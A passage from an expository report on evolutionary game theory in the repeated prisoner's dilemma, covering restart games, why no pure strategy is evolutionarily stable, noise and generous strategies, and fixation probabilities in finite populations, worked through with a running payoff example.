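TFT's threat to retaliate is useless if a defector can leave and find a new partner who doesn't know their history. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, studied a way to sustain cooperation in this situation. Everyone follows a planned sequence of moves, and a player whose partner deviates from it restarts the sequence with someone new.

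In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini asked which sequences would spread in a population. Each player has a sequence of m moves and repeats the last one forever. Two players continue as long as their moves match and start over whenever they differ. Suppose sequences s and t first differ in round τ, and s earns u₁, u₂, … up to that point. Because the same τ rounds then repeat forever, the average payoff of s is

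(u₁ + δu₂ + … + δ^(τ−1)u_τ)/(1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)),

where δ is the discount factor. Two players with the same sequence never restart, so their average is (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + … + δ^(m−1)u_m) + δ^m u_m.

With the running payoffs, δ = 0.9 and m = 3, the two sequences that matter most are DDD, which always defects, and DDC, which cooperates from the third round on:

| Average per round for | against DDC | against DDD |
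|---|---|---|
| DDC | 2.62 | 0.70 |
| DDD | 2.20 | 1 |

Each does better than the other against its own kind. The other six sequences all cooperate in one of the first two rounds, while DDC and DDD both defect in those rounds, so the two earn the same against any of the six. Whether DDD gains on DDC therefore depends only on their own two shares. DDD gains if its share is more than φ times DDC's, where, for S = 0,

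φ = [(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(m−1)) − (T − R)]/P.

Here φ = 2 × 1.71 − 2 = 1.42. Russell and colleagues proved that this boundary is exact for m = 3 when T + P is at least 2R, as it is with the running payoffs. Mixed populations above the boundary end in pure defection, and those below it end with DDC. If starting populations are drawn uniformly, the chance of ending in pure defection is 1/(1 + φ), or 41%, which gives another exact answer for testing a program.

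Cooperation needs the opening defections because they reduce the payoff from restarting with a new partner. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a defector could earn 5, restart and earn 5 again. With one opening defection, exploiting each partner in the second round averages (1 + 5)/2 = 3, the same as steady cooperation, and any discounting makes exploitation better because the 5 comes early. With two, the exploiter's average falls to (1 + 1 + 5)/3 ≈ 2.33. Berker and Conitzer call these opening rounds a hazing period.

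When δ is close to 1, a cooperative sequence is stable if its hazing period is long enough and its last move is C, whatever the moves in between. With the running payoffs, 1 + 2^(m−3) sequences are therefore stable, including pure defection. For m = 7, that is 17 of the 128 sequences, so a modeller has 17 basins to look for.

Russell and colleagues estimated the basins for m = 7 from 100,000 starting points. The largest basins belonged to sequences with longer hazing periods than necessary. The sequence with the highest payoff defects twice and then always cooperates. Its basin shrank as they allowed longer sequences.

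A comparison of two seven-move sequences shows why. At δ = 0.99, the best-paying sequence averages 2.96 against itself, and the one that waits until the seventh round to cooperate averages 2.88 against itself. When they meet, the late cooperator exploits the early one in every third round and averages 2.32, while the early one averages 0.67. Because the best-paying sequence offers a small gain when everyone uses it but a large loss when most players don't, it must start above 78% of a population with only these two to take over.

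Pure defection also becomes less likely as sequences get longer. Its basin can't exceed 1/(1 + φ), which is about 9% for m = 7 and δ = 0.99. This bound approaches zero as m grows and δ approaches 1, but it stays above zero if partners sometimes restart by accident. With the running payoffs, no cooperative sequence is stable if the chance of an accidental restart is one half or more.

These percentages depend on drawing the starting populations evenly. With 128 sequences, even the most common one typically makes up only about 4% of a starting population. The sample almost never includes a population made up almost entirely of defectors, so a small basin for pure defection doesn't mean that such a population would easily shift to cooperation.

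## What happens when any strategy may appear

ALLD is the only ESS among ALLC, ALLD and TFT, but those three leave out almost every way of playing a repeated game. A new strategy might forgive one defection and punish the second, or defect in every seventh round. In general, a strategy is any rule that picks a move for each possible history of play. If any such rule may appear, players never make mistakes and complexity does not reduce payoffs, then no strategy is an ESS.

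### The original claim for tit-for-tat

In 1981, Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, claimed that TFT could resist any other strategy if games were long enough. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives their two conditions:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

At the running payoffs, the bounds are 1/2 and 2/3, so δ = 0.9 satisfies both. The first condition ensures that ALLD earns no more than R against TFT. The second ensures the same for a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. This player averages (T + δS)/(1 + δ), or 2.63.

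Checking these two rivals is enough because TFT remembers only one move. Its partner is always in one of two situations: TFT is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Let V_C and V_D be the highest total payoffs the partner can expect from each situation onwards. Then

V_C = max(3 + 0.9V_C, 5 + 0.9V_D)

V_D = max(0 + 0.9V_C, 1 + 0.9V_D),

where the first option in each line is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The solution is V_C = 30 and V_D = 27. Defecting in the first round would bring at most 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, so the best reply is to cooperate throughout. No strategy, however elaborate, averages more than 3 against TFT. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same method to find a best reply to any strategy with finitely many internal states.

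TFT is therefore a Nash equilibrium even when every strategy is allowed, though its tie with ALLC still keeps it from being an ESS.

### Every pure strategy has a twin

The same problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. If two players use the same pure strategy X, they always make the same moves as each other, so their game follows a single path. Another strategy, Y, can play exactly like X unless the partner's first move differs from X's first move, in which case Y does the opposite of what X would do in round two.

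This exception never comes up among X and Y players, because they all open with the same move. X and Y therefore earn the same against X, and they earn the same against Y. To be an ESS, X would have to earn strictly more than Y against at least one of the two, so X is not an ESS. The argument works for any payoffs and any positive continuation probability. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the result to Selten and Hammerstein (1984).

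ALLD also has twins, such as suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. In a population of ALLD and STFT players, everyone defects in every round.

The proof doesn't cover strategies that randomise after every history, because every history can then occur. According to Brembs, Lorberbaum extended the result to randomising strategies in 1994.

### How a third strategy can favour the twin

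A twin that never behaves differently from the residents does no visible harm. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, made a stronger argument, in which a third strategy gives the twin an actual advantage. Their example, as Brembs describes it, adds STFT and tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which retaliates only after two defections in a row, to a population of TFT. At the running values, the payoffs are:

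| Average per round for | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 2.37 |
| TF2T | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| STFT | 2.63 | 3.2 | 1 |

TFT retaliates against STFT's opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting. TF2T does not retaliate, so STFT copies its cooperation and both cooperate from round two. If mutation keeps a few STFT players in the population, TF2T earns slightly more than TFT and displaces it even without random drift. When STFT makes up 1% of the population, the difference in payoff is 0.0033 per round.

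Once TF2T makes up about 65% of the TFT and TF2T players, a rare STFT player earns more than 3 per round and starts to spread. With only these three strategies, the population ends at about 89% TF2T and 11% STFT. TFT dies out, but cooperation survives, with an average payoff of 2.97 per round. Other newcomers could do more damage. The alternator earns only 2.63 against TFT but 4.05 against TF2T, which never retaliates because the alternator never defects twice in a row.

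Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that, for any pure strategy, some combination of a twin and a third strategy can displace it in this way. Brembs gives the condition as δ > min[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)], which is δ > 1/3 for the payoffs used throughout this report.

The disagreement with Axelrod was partly about what "stable" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets out several definitions, including one from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak:

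| Definition | What resident i needs against every rival j | Does TFT meet it at δ = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's collective stability | j earns no more against i than i does | Yes |
| Maynard Smith's ESS | j earns less against i, or ties and earns less against j than i does | No, because of ALLC |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | j earns less against i, or ties and never earns more than i against any third strategy | No, because of TF2T and STFT |
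| Bendor and Swistak | j earns less against i, or ties and earns no more against j than i does | Yes |

The last definition is neutral stability. Bendor and Swistak showed that infinitely many strategies meet it, so we can't use it to predict which one a population will adopt.

They therefore also asked how large a share of the population a strategy needs to hold its position against any invaders. In long games, strategies that cooperate first and retaliate against defectors need the smallest share, while pure defectors need the largest. In the running example, ALLD needs more than 94% of the population to keep TFT from spreading. One mutant that is hard for TFT to resist opens with a defection to recognise its own kind, cooperates with partners who did the same, and defects forever against everyone else. TFT needs about 54% to hold this mutant off, and the figure approaches one half as games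 get longer. This result supports part of Axelrod's claim, but neutral mutants can still accumulate.

### Why some authors still call ALLD an ESS

Brembs writes that ALLD is an ESS "against single cooperating mutants" and, two sentences later, that no strategy is an ESS. The two statements concern different mutants. Any mutant that ever cooperates with an ALLD player earns less than ALLD does, but twins such as STFT never cooperate with ALLD and earn the same. ALLD becomes an ESS once its twins are excluded or penalised, and they can be excluded simply because a model includes only a short list of strategies.

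Noise can also make ALLD a strict equilibrium. *Instability of Equilibria with Private Monitoring* (Heller 2015) studies players who see imperfect signals of each other's moves, where any signal can follow any move. An ALLD player may therefore look like a cooperator, and STFT loses payoff because it sometimes responds by cooperating. The paper also bounds the size of invasion that ALLD can resist. If we rescale the running payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current round by at least 0.5. ALLD then withstands any mutant with a share of up to 0.5 × (1 − δ), which is 5% at δ = 0.9. This is a little below TFT's exact invasion threshold of 5.9% without noise.

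A third approach is to penalize complexity, as van Veelen and Garcia did. They measured complexity by the number of internal states in a finite automaton, a machine in which each state has a move and a rule for which state comes next. ALLD needs one state and TFT needs two. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) proved that ALLD is the only ESS if players choose the simpler of two machines that earn equal payoffs. STFT then no longer ties with ALLD because it needs a second state.

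*Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) subtracts a small cost from a strategy's payoff for each state in its automaton and studies the replicator equation directly. ALLD is then a strict equilibrium and the only pure strategy that belongs to an asymptotically stable set. However, as δ approaches 1 and the cost approaches zero, even a tiny group of Grim players, who cooperate until someone defects, can take over from ALLD.

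A payoff penalty per state can't distinguish between twins that have the same number of states. Schlag illustrates this with Tat for Tit, whose players defect in round one and then cooperate with each other. Tat for Tit uses both of its states in normal play, so a mutant can't reduce its penalty by dropping one, as ALLC does among TFT players. But it has a twin of equal size that never punishes a later defection. Once this twin is common, a third machine can exploit it.

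The third machine can also protect Tat for Tit. If a few exploiters are always present, they keep the toothless twin from spreading. Schlag found that, under some further conditions on the payoffs, Tat for Tit and its twins are the only strategies besides ALLD that remain stable for very patient players and very small costs. In the running example, a few defectors similarly protect TFT from ALLC. A rare third strategy may thus undermine a resident or defend it, depending on which twin it favours.

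### Mistakes that reach every history

Noise can stabilise cooperation as well as defection. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that if players sometimes make mistakes, a pure strategy can be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes allow every history to arise, so a twin that behaves differently after any of them earns a different payoff. Boyd showed that ALLD and a modified TFT meet this condition.

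Suppose one of two ordinary TFT players defects by accident. At δ = 0.9, a victim who retaliates starts a feud and averages 2.63 per round from then on, while one who forgives restores cooperation and earns 3. Retaliating earns more only if δ is below 2/3. But Axelrod and Hamilton's second condition requires δ to be at least 2/3 for TFT to deter a strategy that alternates between defection and cooperation, so whenever TFT meets that condition, the victim gains nothing by retaliating.

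Contrite tit-for-tat solves this problem by keeping track of who was at fault. A player who defected by accident cooperates in the next round while the victim retaliates once, and then both cooperate again. The victim earns 5 by retaliating instead of 3 by cooperating, so retaliating is now worth it.

Lorberbaum and co-authors similarly argued in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) that the no-ESS result may be a technicality, because it relies on players who are "too perfect". In their model, the chance of cooperating after any history must lie between e and 1 − e, where e is a small positive number. They proved that every ESS must use only these two extreme probabilities. When e is small enough, exactly three strategies with a memory of one move are ESSs: the slightly imperfect versions of WSLS, Grim and ALLD.

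Of these three, only WSLS keeps cooperation going among its own players. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* examined all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies in an infinitely repeated game with rare errors. The only ones that almost always cooperate with themselves are ALLC, WSLS and a strategy that cooperates except after mutual defection. ALLC and the last of these keep cooperating with a partner who always defects, so neither is an equilibrium.

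WSLS is an equilibrium only for some payoffs. An ALLD player alternates between T and P against it. Imhof and colleagues calculate that WSLS can keep ALLD out if R > (T + P)/2 and errors are rare enough. If helping costs c and gives the partner b, this condition on the payoffs becomes b > 2c.

In the running example, (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so in an endless game without errors, ALLD earns as much against WSLS as WSLS earns against itself. The error terms that Imhof and colleagues derive break this tie. ALLD averages 3 − 1.5ε against WSLS, and WSLS averages 3 − 5ε against itself, so ALLD can invade. Discounting also favours ALLD. A single defection against WSLS gains T − R in one round and loses R − P in the next, which deters defectors only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). Here that bound is 1, so no game with a finite expected length is long enough to deter them. If T were 4 instead of 5, the bound would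 be 1/2.

The result for WSLS also requires both players to move at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found that when players take turns, every memory-one strategy that sustains full cooperation despite errors must randomise, and none of these strategies is an ESS.

### How generous tit-for-tat can be

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and cooperates with probability q after the partner has defected. The generosity ends feuds. After a single accidental defection, cooperation returns in 1/q rounds on average if no further errors occur. But too much generosity invites exploitation. For a nearly endless game, Brembs gives the limit as

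q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)],

which is min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3 at the running payoffs.

The second term limits what ALLD can earn, which averages qT + (1 − q)P per round and exceeds R if q is above 1/2. The first term deals with a partner who defects once, gaining T − R = 2, and then cooperates. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the partner's payoff by R − S = 3. The expected loss of 3(1 − q) offsets the gain only if q is at most 1/3. In the running example, with ten expected rounds, the loss is also multiplied by δ, which lowers the limit on q to 0.26.

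Staying below the limit doesn't make generous tit-for-tat an ESS, even with errors. In a nearly endless game with q = 0.2, a player who retaliates after an accident gains 2 and then loses 2.4 on average, because the partner can't tell retaliation from an unprovoked defection. The response that deters defectors therefore also makes forgiving more profitable than retaliating. ALLC always forgives, so it can invade. WSLS and contrite tit-for-tat avoid this problem because they also take the player's own earlier moves into account.

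### Strategies that make cooperation the best reply

Akin asked which memory-one strategies prevent any partner, however long its memory, from earning more than R in the long run. He considered endless games without discounting and strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation. He called such a strategy "good" if no partner can earn more than R, and a partner can earn R only when the strategy's user also earns R. If no partner can exceed R but one can earn R while the user earns less, the strategy is only "of Nash type".

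The proof starts from the fact that a player who switches from cooperating to defecting must switch back before doing it again. Over a long game, the two kinds of switch are therefore equally common. Let v_CD and the other v's again be the long-run shares of the four outcomes, with the user's move first. Since the user never switches after mutual cooperation,

(1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD.

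This holds whatever the partner does. The partner's average payoff exceeds R by

(T − R)v_CD − (R − S)v_DC − (R − P)v_DD.

Replacing v_CD using the first equation leaves only v_DC and v_DD. If p_CD is below 1, the result can't be positive as long as

p_DC(T − R)/(R − S) ≤ 1 − p_CD and p_DD(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ 1 − p_CD.

If both inequalities are strict, the partner can earn R only by cooperating in essentially every round, which makes the strategy good. At the running payoffs, the two left-hand sides are 2p_DC/3 and p_DD:

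| Strategy | 2p_DC/3 | p_DD | 1 − p_CD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | Good |
| Grim | 0 | 0 | 1 | Good |
| Generous TFT, q = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Good |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Nash type |
| WSLS | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nash type |
| ALLC | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | Neither |

WSLS illustrates the difference between the two categories. An ALLD player averages 3 against it, as a cooperator would, and so has no reason to start cooperating. The WSLS player averages only 0.5.

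A good strategy gives a partner who cares only about their own payoff a reason to cooperate. It can still lose out in evolution, where a strategy must also do well compared with others. It has no protection against twins such as ALLC, which cooperates with every good strategy and so earns the mutual-cooperation payoff R too.

### All the equilibria among reactive strategies

A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) identifies every Nash equilibrium in reactive strategies for infinitely repeated additive games with any finite number of moves available in each round. In an additive game, each payoff is the sum of one amount set by the player's own move and another set by the partner's. Games in which helping costs c and gives the partner b are additive.

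In such games, at least one best reply to a reactive strategy always makes the same move, so the test only has to cover partners who repeat a single move. Each equilibrium corresponds to a set of moves its players use with each other. Partners who repeat a single move from this set must all earn the same payoff, and partners who repeat any other move must not earn more.

For two moves, let p be the chance of cooperating after cooperation and q the chance after defection. An ALLC partner earns pb − c and an ALLD partner earns qb. The theorem then gives three classes:

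| Moves used among themselves | Condition | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only cooperation | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b | q ≤ 2/3 |
| Only defection | q = 0 and p ≤ c/b | p ≤ 1/3 |
| Both | p − q = c/b | p − q = 1/3 |

The first move must also fit the class when it affects the long-run outcome. For example, TFT sustains full cooperation only if it starts by cooperating.

The strategies in the third class are called equalizers because every partner earns the same against them, which makes them easy to invade. Against equalizers, ALLD earns as much as an equalizer does. Against ALLD, it earns more than an equalizer does, because it never gives up payoff to help a defector. Heller found the same weakness in a broad family of equilibria in which players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, in games with private, noisy signals. In simulations of a game with a third, moderately cooperative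 move, Lesigang and colleagues found that equilibria using fewer moves arose more often and tended to last longer.

The running example's payoffs are not additive, because T + S differs from R + P, so testing a strategy against only unconditional partners is not enough. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.4 would pass that test, since ALLD earns only 2.6 against it, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But the alternator averages (5 + 0.4 × 3)/2 = 3.1 against it.

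### Leaving any equilibrium in two steps

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that without errors or costs, every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly if the continuation probability is large enough. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into the population and gives a second mutant an advantage it wouldn't otherwise have.

With the running example's payoffs, one construction shows how any pure equilibrium X can be invaded. A neutral mutant plays like X until its partner departs from X's opening move, then cooperates unconditionally. It ties with X because both make the same opening move and continue to play identically. A second mutant makes the opposite opening move from X and then defects forever. Against the neutral mutant, it earns at least 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 per round, while no pure strategy averages more than 3 against itself. The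 second mutant can therefore invade once enough neutral mutants have accumulated.

Other paths change how much a population cooperates. In one, a population drifts from TFT to ALLC, which lets in ALLD. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a path from defection to cooperation, which starts when STFT drifts into a population of ALLD. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can then invade. At the running values, it earns 0.81 against ALLD but 2.7 against STFT, so it spreads once STFT makes up about 10% of the population. If only these three strategies are present, ALLD then dies out and average earnings rise from 1 to 2.97.

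To test whether populations change this way, García and van Veelen simulated players whose strategies were finite automata with no limit on the number of states. In the examples they present, T was 4, δ was 0.75, and one player in 10,000 mutated each generation. A mutation added or removed a state, changed a state's move, or redirected one of its transitions.

The program in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* described each population by the most common strategies that together made up at least 90% of it, so a few unsuccessful mutants didn't count as a change. It then checked whether the population was at an equilibrium and recorded how each equilibrium ended. It classified an exit as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants came first and a mutant with an advantage followed. It counted exits caused by a mutant with a disadvantage separately. The paper reports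 that indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of exits in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

These percentages depend somewhat on the 90% cutoff. A much higher cutoff would count every failed mutant as an exit, and a much lower one would hide equilibria in which two strategies coexist. The program could confirm only equilibria consisting of a single pure strategy, so it may have missed some mixed ones.

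García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies can't prevent these cycles, and that research should focus on which mutants appear and how often. However, strategies can tie exactly in their model because players make no mistakes and extra states don't lower their payoffs. With one error per hundred moves, STFT would earn about 0.009 less per round than ALLD in a population of defectors, because it would respond to accidental cooperation. Selection would then work weakly against the first step toward cooperation, but in a small population chance can easily outweigh a difference of that size.

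## Finite populations and chance

In the running example, the replicator equation predicts that fifty TFT players among a thousand always die out, because their 5% share is below the 5.9% threshold. If individuals imitate one another one at a time, and who copies whom is partly random, TFT can take over about a third of the time. ALLD earns only 0.017 more per round at that mix, so chance easily outweighs the difference. The equation describes average change, which is a poor guide when a strategy has few players, when two strategies earn nearly the same, or when there is enough time for unlikely events to happen.

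### One birth or one imitation at a time

Most models of small populations use one of two processes, both of which keep the population size N fixed. At each step of the Moran process, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* sets fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection intensity. At w = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction, and at w = 1 fitness equals the payoff. García and Traulsen give another common choice, exp(β × payoff), where the selection intensity β can be any positive number.

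In the pairwise-comparison process, a randomly chosen player looks at another, the role model, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/[1 + exp(−β(π_R − π_F))],

where π_R is the role model's payoff and π_F the player's own. With per-round payoffs and β = 1, a player copies someone who earns 2 more with a probability of 88%, and someone who earns 0.1 more with a probability of 52.5%. Players sometimes copy people who earn less than they do, which never happens under the proportional imitation behind the replicator equation.

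The mutation rate, μ, is the chance that an offspring or an imitator takes up a random strategy instead of copying an existing one. With μ = 0, one strategy must eventually take over the whole population, because a strategy that has disappeared can't return.

In the replicator equation, selection intensity affects only the speed of change. In a finite population, it determines how often luck overrides payoffs.

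### The chance of taking over

Suppose i individuals play strategy A, with fitness f_i, and the rest play B, with fitness g_i. In the Moran process, A gains a player when an A player reproduces and a B player dies, and loses one when a B player reproduces and an A player dies. Both probabilities are proportional to the number of A players times the number of B players. This product cancels in their ratio, so a gain is f_i/g_i times as likely as a loss.

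Let φ_i be the chance that A eventually takes over. It must equal the average of the chances after the next change, weighted by how likely each change is, so

f_i(φ_{i+1} − φ_i) = g_i(φ_i − φ_{i−1}).

Each additional A player therefore raises the chance of a takeover by g_i/f_i times as much as the previous one did. All these increases add up to 1, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. The first increase, φ_1, is the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over:

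ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2)…(g_k/f_k)].

If the strategies are equally fit, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Selection favours A replacing B if ρ > 1/N. Under pairwise comparison, each ratio becomes exp(−β × A's payoff lead). The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same ratios, so the two processes have identical fixation probabilities.

Players don't play against themselves, which matters in small groups. With i TFT players and everyone else playing ALLD, TFT's lead in the running example is (1.7i − 0.1N − 2)/(N − 1). In a population of 100, TFT needs eight players to move ahead. At β = 1, the formula gives:

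| Population size N | Chance that one TFT player replaces ALLD | Relative to 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00081 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

In a population of two, TFT's only partner is a defector, and cooperating with it helps a direct competitor. In a population of 10,000, TFT needs nearly 600 players before selection favors it. Populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation, as *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* also reports for games of ten rounds.

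Even at N = 100, about 22 out of 23 TFT mutants disappear. But a single ALLD player among 99 TFT players is far less likely to take over, with a chance of about 10⁻³³.

### The one-third law

The formula becomes simpler when selection is weak. If β is small, exp(−z) is close to 1 − z, and the fixation probability satisfies

1/ρ ≈ N − β Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} (N − i) × (A's lead when it has i players).

Selection favours A if the sum is positive. The weight N − i falls linearly as A's share of the population rises from 0 to 1, so A's payoff advantage over B counts most when A is rare. In a large population, these weights form a triangle with its mean at a share of one third. A's advantage also changes linearly with its share, so its weighted average equals its value at one third. Under weak selection in a large population, A is therefore more likely than a neutral mutant to replace B if it earns more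 than B when a third of the population plays A.

If each strategy is a best reply to itself, the condition is that A's invasion threshold x* is below 1/3. This is equivalent to a + 2b > c + 2d, where A earns a against A and b against B, and B earns c against A and d against B.

For TFT and ALLD with an average of m rounds, the running example's payoffs give x* = 1/(2m − 3). This is below one third when m exceeds 3, or equivalently when δ exceeds 2/3. With between two and three rounds, TFT is still a best reply to itself, but selection opposes TFT replacing ALLD. Small populations need longer games. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* gives a minimum of 10.5 rounds for three individuals and 6.75 for four, so the ten rounds in the running example are enough when N ≥ 4.

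The one-third law holds only if selection is weak enough for the size of the population. The threshold of 5.9% is far below one third, yet at N = 1,000 and β = 1 a TFT mutant is less likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant. At β = 0.1 it is about five times as likely to do so as a neutral mutant. For any fixed selection intensity, a mutant's chance of replacing a strict Nash equilibrium goes to zero as the population grows.

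These results also change the definition of evolutionary stability. The 2004 paper defines B as evolutionarily stable at population size N if a single A player is less fit than the B residents and A's fixation probability is below 1/N. Against TFT, ALLD meets the first condition but, under weak selection, fails the second when N is 4 or more. Population size alone can reverse which strategy is stable. In one of the paper's examples, both strategies meet the classical definition, but only B meets the new one in populations of up to 12, both do from 13 to 52, and only A does from 53 upwards.

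### Following only uniform populations

With three strategies and 100 individuals, a population has 5,151 possible states. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The population is then nearly always uniform, so we can ignore all but the three states in which everyone uses the same strategy.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut gives the correct long-run shares of time as the mutation rate approaches zero. One builds a Markov chain with one state for each strategy. The chance of moving from "everyone plays i" to "everyone plays j" is the chance that a j mutant arises, multiplied by its fixation probability. For the running example with N = 100 and β = 1, the fixation probabilities are:

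| Single mutant | among ALLC | among ALLD | among TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | – | almost 0 | 0.01 |
| ALLD | 0.87 | – | almost 0 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 0.044 | – |

Let t_C, t_D and t_T be the shares of time that the population spends at each strategy. If all mutations are equally likely, moves into and out of each state must balance:

0.044 t_D = 0.87 t_C

0.01 t_T = 0.044 t_D + 0.01 t_C.

The population spends about 1% of the time at ALLC, 18% at ALLD and 81% at TFT. It moves from ALLD to TFT, drifts to ALLC, and then returns to ALLD. The drift is slow because ALLC has no advantage among TFT players. On average, 100 ALLC mutants must appear before one takes over a TFT population, but only 23 TFT mutants must appear before one takes over an ALLD population.

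For cost-free TFT, this comparison gives a ratio of time at TFT to time at ALLD that is close to Nρ, the last column of the earlier table. At N = 1,000 the population spends 45% of its time at TFT and 55% at ALLD, and at N = 10,000 it spends almost all of its time at ALLD.

The result depends on which mutations are common as well as on payoffs. If TFT players mutated to ALLC ten times as often, TFT's share of time at N = 100 would fall from 81% to 30%. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strict equilibria and ten individuals in which the population plays the second strategy 6% of the time. Making players of that strategy a hundred times less likely to mutate raises its share to 87%. A modeller who uses equal mutation rates is therefore making an assumption about behaviour, even if the rates are vanishingly small.

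### When a population stays near tit-for-tat

Imhof and colleagues (2005) reported that a population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT can spend essentially all its time at TFT, although ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium. By chance, a TFT mutant can end a period of defection, and the length of each period depends on the fixation probabilities.

In the rare-mutation chain, this outcome requires the game to be long compared with the population size. In an endless game without errors or discounting, TFT has no initial disadvantage against ALLD, so at β = 1 the share of time the population spends at TFT rises with N, from 90% for 100 individuals to 97% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. With δ fixed at 0.9, TFT's disadvantage when rare outweighs all other effects once N is large enough, and the population stays at ALLD.

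A cost of playing TFT makes the result more sensitive to selection intensity. With a cost of 0.09 per round, N = 100 and β = 1, an ALLC mutant replaces TFT with a probability of 8.6%, compared with 1% without the cost, and the share of time the population spends at TFT drops to 16%. At β = 0.1, the cost matters less relative to chance, and the population spends 56% of its time at TFT.

Errors can also reverse the result. In 2007, Imhof and colleagues analysed infinitely repeated games with errors, in which a player who helps loses c and the partner gains b. They first let the mutation rate go to zero and then let the population grow. With only ALLD and TFT, the population stays at TFT whenever b exceeds c, but adding ALLC moves it to ALLD.

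Because TFT players retaliate against each other after errors, a single ALLC player can take over a TFT population with a probability that doesn't shrink as the population size N grows. A single defector can then take over the ALLC population in the same way. To return, TFT must overcome a small initial disadvantage, and the probability that it does so shrinks exponentially with N. This easy route from TFT to defection through ALLC doesn't exist when there are only two strategies.

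There is also a general test for very weak selection. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derived conditions for which strategy will be most common at low, high and intermediate mutation rates. For large populations with rare mutation, one averages

a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii

over all strategies i, and the strategy k with the highest average is the most common. The running matrix gives 0.5 for both ALLD and TFT and −1 for ALLC. With frequent mutation, what counts is the payoff against an even mix of strategies, which favours ALLD. TFT's large share of time at N = 100 thus depends on selection being stronger than this, but not so strong that TFT can never get started.

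### Which strategies the model includes

García and Traulsen object that ALLC, ALLD and TFT are a biased selection. Eight deterministic strategies respond only to the partner's last move, counting different opening moves, and the usual model leaves out five of them.

The bias exists even when payoffs have no effect. A population that drifts at random among uniform states of ALLC, ALLD and TFT cooperates two thirds of the time, because two of the three strategies cooperate with themselves. When all eight strategies are included, the average cooperation rate is one half.

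García and Traulsen compared the sets in simulations with N = 20, β = 1, δ = 0.9, a mutation rate of 0.001, and T = 4 instead of 5. The three-strategy set overstated cooperation by an amount they call "modest but noticeable", but cooperation still evolved with the full set. A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects could be about as common as ALLD, although most models would leave it out. Under very strong selection, TFT and ALLD were again the most common strategies.

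Giving players a better memory can have a larger effect. Baek and colleagues used the rare-mutation chain to compare deterministic strategies in endlessly repeated games, with N = 100, an error rate of 0.01 and w = 0.1. Their first set contained ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-TFT, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. In their main example, the population played ALLD 61.9% of the time.

Their second set contained all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. When the cost of cooperation was low, WSLS was the most common strategy at 26.0%, compared with 10.9% for ALLD. In an example where the cost exceeded half the benefit, ALLD rose to 26.6% and WSLS fell to 7.8%. With stronger selection and low costs, the population could consist of WSLS players almost all the time.

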